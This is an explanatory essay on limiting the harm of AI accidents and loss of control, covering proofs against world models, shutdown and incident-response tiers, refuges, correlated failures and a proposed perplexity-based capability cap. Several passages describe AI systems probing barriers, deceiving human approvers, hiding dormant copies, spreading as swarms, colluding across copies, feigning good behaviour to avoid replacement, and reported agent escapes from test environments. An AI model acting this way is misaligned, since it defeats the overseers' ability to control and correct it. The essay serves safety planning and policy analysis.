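If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. If C is as large as 1/R, the bound is worthless.

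*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger AI agents built around the predictor. The omission of honest mistakes is serious wherever one wrong answer could cause a disaster. For example, an honest predictor could have missed the lithium-7 reaction at Bikini if nothing in its data pointed to it.

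### Proofs against a model of the world

A proof can limit the size of an accident if it shows that the system's harmful effects will stay below a certain size. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

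Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 100-cubic-metre tank, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. According to the world model, the pump adds at most two cubic metres a minute, a sensor triggers a valve when the tank reaches 90 cubic metres, and the valve closes within three minutes. The tank can therefore never hold more than 90 + 2 × 3 = 96 cubic metres. This is true whatever the AI system does, so nobody needs to understand how it makes decisions. But the proof holds only if the world model is right. If the sensor sticks at 80, for example, the tank can overflow.

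The usual objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. A tank is easy to model, but a system that gives medical advice or trades with other companies affects people, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things that people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, though the proof gets harder as the range widens.

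They also reply that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a chance ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but with an ε of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and as with the collider arguments, a mistake in that estimate could matter more than anything in the proof.

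They also reply that an AI system can carry out a complicated and catastrophic plan only if accurate models of the world are possible, and that people could then use such models for safety too. This reply seems weaker, because a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful action, while an attacker needs one accurate enough for only a single plan to work. A system can also cause an accident because its model of the world is poor.

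Proponents' best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then inspect the assumptions, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the world stops matching them. For example, a second sensor in a tank could reveal that the first had stuck.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to show that proving limits on behaviour could work for advanced AI in safety-critical industries. It hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs. ARIA changed course in November 2025 because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved so fast that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised models. By May 2026, £18 million had moved to those tools and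 timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much faster to produce, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where the system to be modelled is often a computer program, much simpler than a city or an economy. Even there, the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

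## When an AI system takes control of critical capabilities

Most of the limits described so far rest on the assumption that the failing part will not act to make the failure worse. Unlike a flood, an AI system might look for weak points in a limit that stood between it and its goal. If such a system also runs a power grid or a pathogen laboratory, the size of the accident depends on which limits it cannot remove.

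### What the old limits still provide

The amount of material present is the hardest limit to remove, since no AI system can release chlorine that isn't there. But an AI system may be able to increase the amount. Suppose a waterworks with ten one-tonne cylinders of chlorine lets an AI system order supplies. The worst case is then however much chlorine suppliers would deliver before somebody noticed. The owner could limit the worst case to ten tonnes again by building a store with room for only ten cylinders. Requiring a person to approve each delivery would also help, unless the system deceived that person.

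Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends relying on physical and mathematical constraints that even a very intelligent system could not get round. For example, every large power station could have a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network, and restarting the station could require two people on site. Robots could have hardware that requires regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. A robot would stop when its permission ran out, even if nobody could reach it to switch it off. Gruetzemacher accepts that these examples need much more technical detail.

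A barrier gives less protection against a system that searches for flaws in it. Suppose one action in a million would expose a flaw in an isolated computer environment. A program that takes 1,000 actions at random has about a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, but a system that is good at finding flaws may find it within a few actions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

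Barriers can still force an AI system to take risks. Researchers at RAND have suggested closing off the most reliable methods of attack, so that an AI would have to use methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people. If a plan needs five such steps, and each has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance that all five go unnoticed is about a third. That is much too high, but it is better than leaving open an attack that needs only one step that nobody would notice.

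Dividing a system helps only if the AI cannot reach the other parts. In 2003, the converters on Québec's links stopped the blackout from spreading into the province, but an AI system that could change their settings could remove that protection. Unlike an overloaded power line, it might also find passwords in one region that work in the next.

Backups lose the most value when an AI system takes control. Multiplying the chances that two generators fail makes sense when they fail by accident, but a system acting to cut the power could disable the backup first. In the beta-factor model, this would put β close to 1. A backup the system can't disable is still useful. For example, staff who practise running a water supply by hand can switch off the AI system without cutting off the water.

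### Costly or impossible to regain control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats the extremely costly and impossible cases separately. A plan for regaining control is useless if nobody can regain it, so people have to prevent the impossible case. For instance, keeping a physical shutdown mechanism at each power station might make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible.

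When recovery is possible but costly, Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. Loss of control is accidental if it comes from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and adversarial if an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An accidental loss could occur, for example, if many AI agents competed for electricity or money so fast that they exhausted the supply before anyone could intervene.

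Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. If the breaker itself stops working, it should disconnect the system by default. Against an adversary, people would instead authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The measures also depend on how serious the incident is:

| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
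|---|---|---|
| Class 0: people can deal with it without disrupting more than about one data centre | Automatic off switches, isolation, pauses for human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| Class 1: serious enough to justify restricting infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks, controls on computing power | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, international cooperation |
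| Class 2: serious enough to justify widespread shutdowns | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify each class of response should roughly equal the damage the response would do.

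This rule has some merit. Suppose a shutdown would cost £100 billion, and the authorities order it only once the incident has done £100 billion of damage. If the incident ends by itself after £30 billion of damage, they avoid a needless shutdown. If it keeps growing, the total cost is £200 billion, twice the cost of shutting down immediately. Either way, the total is at most double what it would have been with perfect foresight.

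That guarantee requires a shutdown that works immediately. If the damage doubles every day and the shutdown takes three days, the incident alone costs £800 billion. The rule also fails if the system does little visible damage while it prepares and then a great deal in one step. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, although an adversarial system would probably try to make both difficult.

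Circuit breakers seem poorly suited to one accident in the framework, a gradual loss of control over many years. If a country slowly hands its hospitals and food distribution to AI systems until nobody remembers how to run them, there may be no particular day when a breaker should act. Switching the AI systems off would then itself cause a disaster.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Stopping an AI system doesn't necessarily remove the danger. If agents caused an accident by coordinating with each other, engineers might only have to disable whatever connected them. But an adversarial system could have left dormant copies of itself on other devices that could restart when people restored the networks. Replacing all the affected computers and networks would make it much more certain that the system was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had been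 almost bad enough to threaten humanity's survival.

Gruetzemacher also wants governments to prepare for the harm a shutdown would do. Leaders would then be more willing to order one. Suppose shutting down a national grid would kill 10,000 people, and losing control of an AI system would kill ten million. The shutdown saves lives on average if the chance of losing control is above one in 1,000. If stores of food, medicine and fuel would cut the deaths from a shutdown to 1,000, that threshold falls to one in 10,000.

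Easier shutdowns would also lead to more false alarms. If the leaders ordered a shutdown whenever the chance of losing control was one in 10,000, they would on average order 10,000 shutdowns for each loss of control they prevented, and each shutdown would kill 1,000 people. The shutdowns would cause as many deaths as they prevented, but no government would carry out a second one. It might be better to keep the threshold fairly high and use the preparations to reduce deaths when a shutdown is needed.

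According to Gruetzemacher, good preparations might also deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. Deterrence works only if the system weighs its chances and believes people would carry out the threat. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Governments and companies have to choose between spending money on preventing an accident, stopping it from growing and helping people to survive it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare these for the most extreme accidents. They call them three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. The chance that a particular danger causes human extinction is

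p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the AI system causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, meaning that it kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, multiplying them gives a one in 1,000 chance of extinction.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one the available money could halve the most times. Comparing percentage points can mislead. Cutting c from 10% to 5% halves the risk, while cutting g from 20% to 15% reduces it by only a quarter, although both are cuts of five points. If £100 million could either halve c once or halve e twice, spending it on resilience would do more good.

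When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is usually hard. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, people can do little to keep the catastrophe from becoming global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on detecting and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, they expect a large enough budget to do the most good when divided among them, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. A small budget may do more good if spent on a single layer.

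"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" (2020) classifies a hypothetical AI system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as an "unseen" risk, because nobody at the time knew of a machine-learning method that could produce one. Developers now test for such behaviour, so the danger better fits the paper's category of accidents, which covers harms that people foresee but do not intend. Prevention is therefore more promising, because engineers can design safeguards against a failure they have already imagined.

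The three numbers are easy to get wrong for AI, because the abilities that help a system past one layer probably help it past the next. Suppose 90% of the dangerous systems developers might build have a 1% chance of getting past any given layer, and the other 10% have a 50% chance. The average chance per layer is about 6%. Multiplying the three averages gives a chance of extinction of about one in 5,000, but the correct figure is about one in 80. Most systems that get past prevention are the more capable ones, so g is about 43% and e about 50%. The formula allows for this, because g and e apply only to dangers that have already got past the earlier layers, but someone who estimated them from ordinary software failures would miss the effect.

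Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. Michael Vermeer of RAND has proposed an AI system that would hunt down and remove a rogue one, but Gruetzemacher points out that this system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Building it would improve the response to a loss of control but create another system that could get out of control.

### Refuges

A refuge is meant to keep a few people alive through a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone else. Karim Jebari, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, has suggested underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Keeping them occupied matters because there may be no warning. For example, a pandemic that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill could infect people before they went inside.

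Nick Beckstead has argued that new refuges would add little, because there are already isolated peoples, submarine crews and shelters. How much a new refuge would add depends on whether it would survive catastrophes that the others would not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a global catastrophe would kill everyone, including submarine crews. A refuge that would survive in half of those cases would reduce the chance of extinction to 5%. If anything that reached the submarines would also reach the refuge, the chance would stay close to 10%.

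An AI system trying to leave no survivors could look for refuges and plan around them. By contrast, a virus reaches an isolated place only if something carries it there, and food shortages do less harm to people with their own supplies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the AI case an agency risk. They think refuges might still help against such a risk, particularly if the people inside could respond after most infrastructure had broken down. A refuge would probably have to stay off computer networks and keep its location secret, which is difficult for a large building project with regular staff changes.

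Even a successful refuge does little to limit the number of deaths. If it holds 1,000 people, it saves 1,000 out of eight billion. Its value comes almost entirely from the chance that the survivors could rebuild.

People might also survive everywhere and still lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over their future and any realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen gradually while people remained alive and prosperous, and a refuge offers no obvious protection against it.

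### One AI system or many

A country could let one AI system control all its power stations or divide them equally among ten systems. Dividing them limits the damage from a single failure, as storing explosives in separate buildings does. One failing system could cut off only a tenth of the supply, and operators could use the other stations to restore some of it. There is also a political argument for having several developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

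Suppose each of the ten systems has a 1% chance per year of taking control of its power stations. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten take control in the same year is one in 10²⁰. The chance that at least one does is about 10%, so the country has more accidents than it would with a single system, but almost never loses all its power stations. But if all ten are copies of one model, a single flaw could affect them all, and the chance of losing every station could be close to 1%, in which case the country would have gained very little by dividing control.

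Regions could well choose to run copies of the same model, because each would probably want the best one available. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Buying from different companies would help less than expected, since their models also make many of the same mistakes.

Christiano has called the simultaneous failure of many AI systems a "correlated automation failure". In *What failure looks like* (2019), he imagined one starting with an ordinary shock, such as a war or a cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave in the unfamiliar conditions, which would make conditions stranger for the others. He also thought some systems might behave well only to avoid being replaced. They would lose that reason once society depended on AI too heavily to recover from such a failure.

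Separate systems might also act together on purpose. Supporters of division hope that AI systems would watch each other and report any that misbehaved. That could work if their goals differed, but copies of one model might have the same unintended goal and protect each other. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do.

Having many systems can also make them harder to stop. Operators can disconnect a single system in one data centre. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. None of them would be very capable, but together they would be hard to remove. (Whether they could multiply faster than people removed them depends on their reproduction number, as with a virus.)

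Dividing control among copies of one AI model works well against faults that affect a single copy, such as a stolen password or a bad installation, but poorly against a flaw that came from training, because all the copies share it. A country that used three unrelated models in different regions would limit a training flaw to about a third of its supply, provided that the models could not influence each other and the remaining regions could cope. However, two of the three models would probably not be the best available.

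### Is today's AI too weak to do much harm?

METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has suggested that the systems' limited abilities are the main protection at present. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training in good behaviour. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

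The review was fairly brief. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is still credible, partly because Anthropic's own argument also starts with what its models are able to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. It lists as limitations that these abilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

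An AI system's weakness limits the damage it can do only while it stays weak, and AI companies are working to make their systems more capable. American reactor engineers lost confidence in containment once reactors grew large enough, even though nothing had gone wrong. AI systems may reach a similar point sooner, because they increasingly help develop their successors. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from this kind of automation had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

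A weak AI system can also do serious harm if it already has dangerous access. Knight Capital's trading program had no intelligence, but it did great damage because Knight had connected it to the stock market. An AI system would need considerable ability to break into a power grid, but much less to cause a blackout if the operator had already given it control. METR's conclusion is therefore most reassuring about systems that would have to gain such access themselves.

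### A cap on capability

If AI systems are safe mainly because they are weak, one way to keep them safe is to limit how capable they become. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

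They argued that the rules should be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September, after one of its agents had got out of a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a speed limit that day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

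A cap needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. If the model gives the correct next words in a passage probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three predictions. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model has a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

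Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post). A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

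Kaplan's next objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any word containing a Z, which makes the product in the formula zero and the perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might find it hard to decide whether a subtler change to the training data was cheating.

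Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the cap could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, of its ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

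Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasting, warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from fully using. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a company that broke a two-year-old cap could use a ninefold improvement at once. Someone could also steal the unused methods. People might then have little warning before they had to monitor a much stronger model with tools they had tested only on weaker ones.

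Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, although they prefer other ways to slow AI down. A delay gives people more time to work on safety, and it does net harm only if a later burst of progress outweighs that benefit. Companies might also raise the cap gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant cheating and amend the standard. They accept that the cap misses progress made after pretraining, a problem that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged when he proposed the cap. They think existing pretrained models might already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They conclude that a cap on perplexity is incomplete, not that it would be harmful. That seems right unless companies treat the cap as a substitute for stricter limits.

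Even a perfect measure of capability would not set a maximum on the harm from an accident. The proposed cap applies to each model, so a company could stay below it and still run a million copies, or connect one copy to a power grid. Similarly, a cap on the size of a reactor would not limit how many reactors a company built or how close to a city it built them.

The cap would also depend on companies choosing to comply, much as a chemical plant's storage limit depends on workers not filling the tank. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
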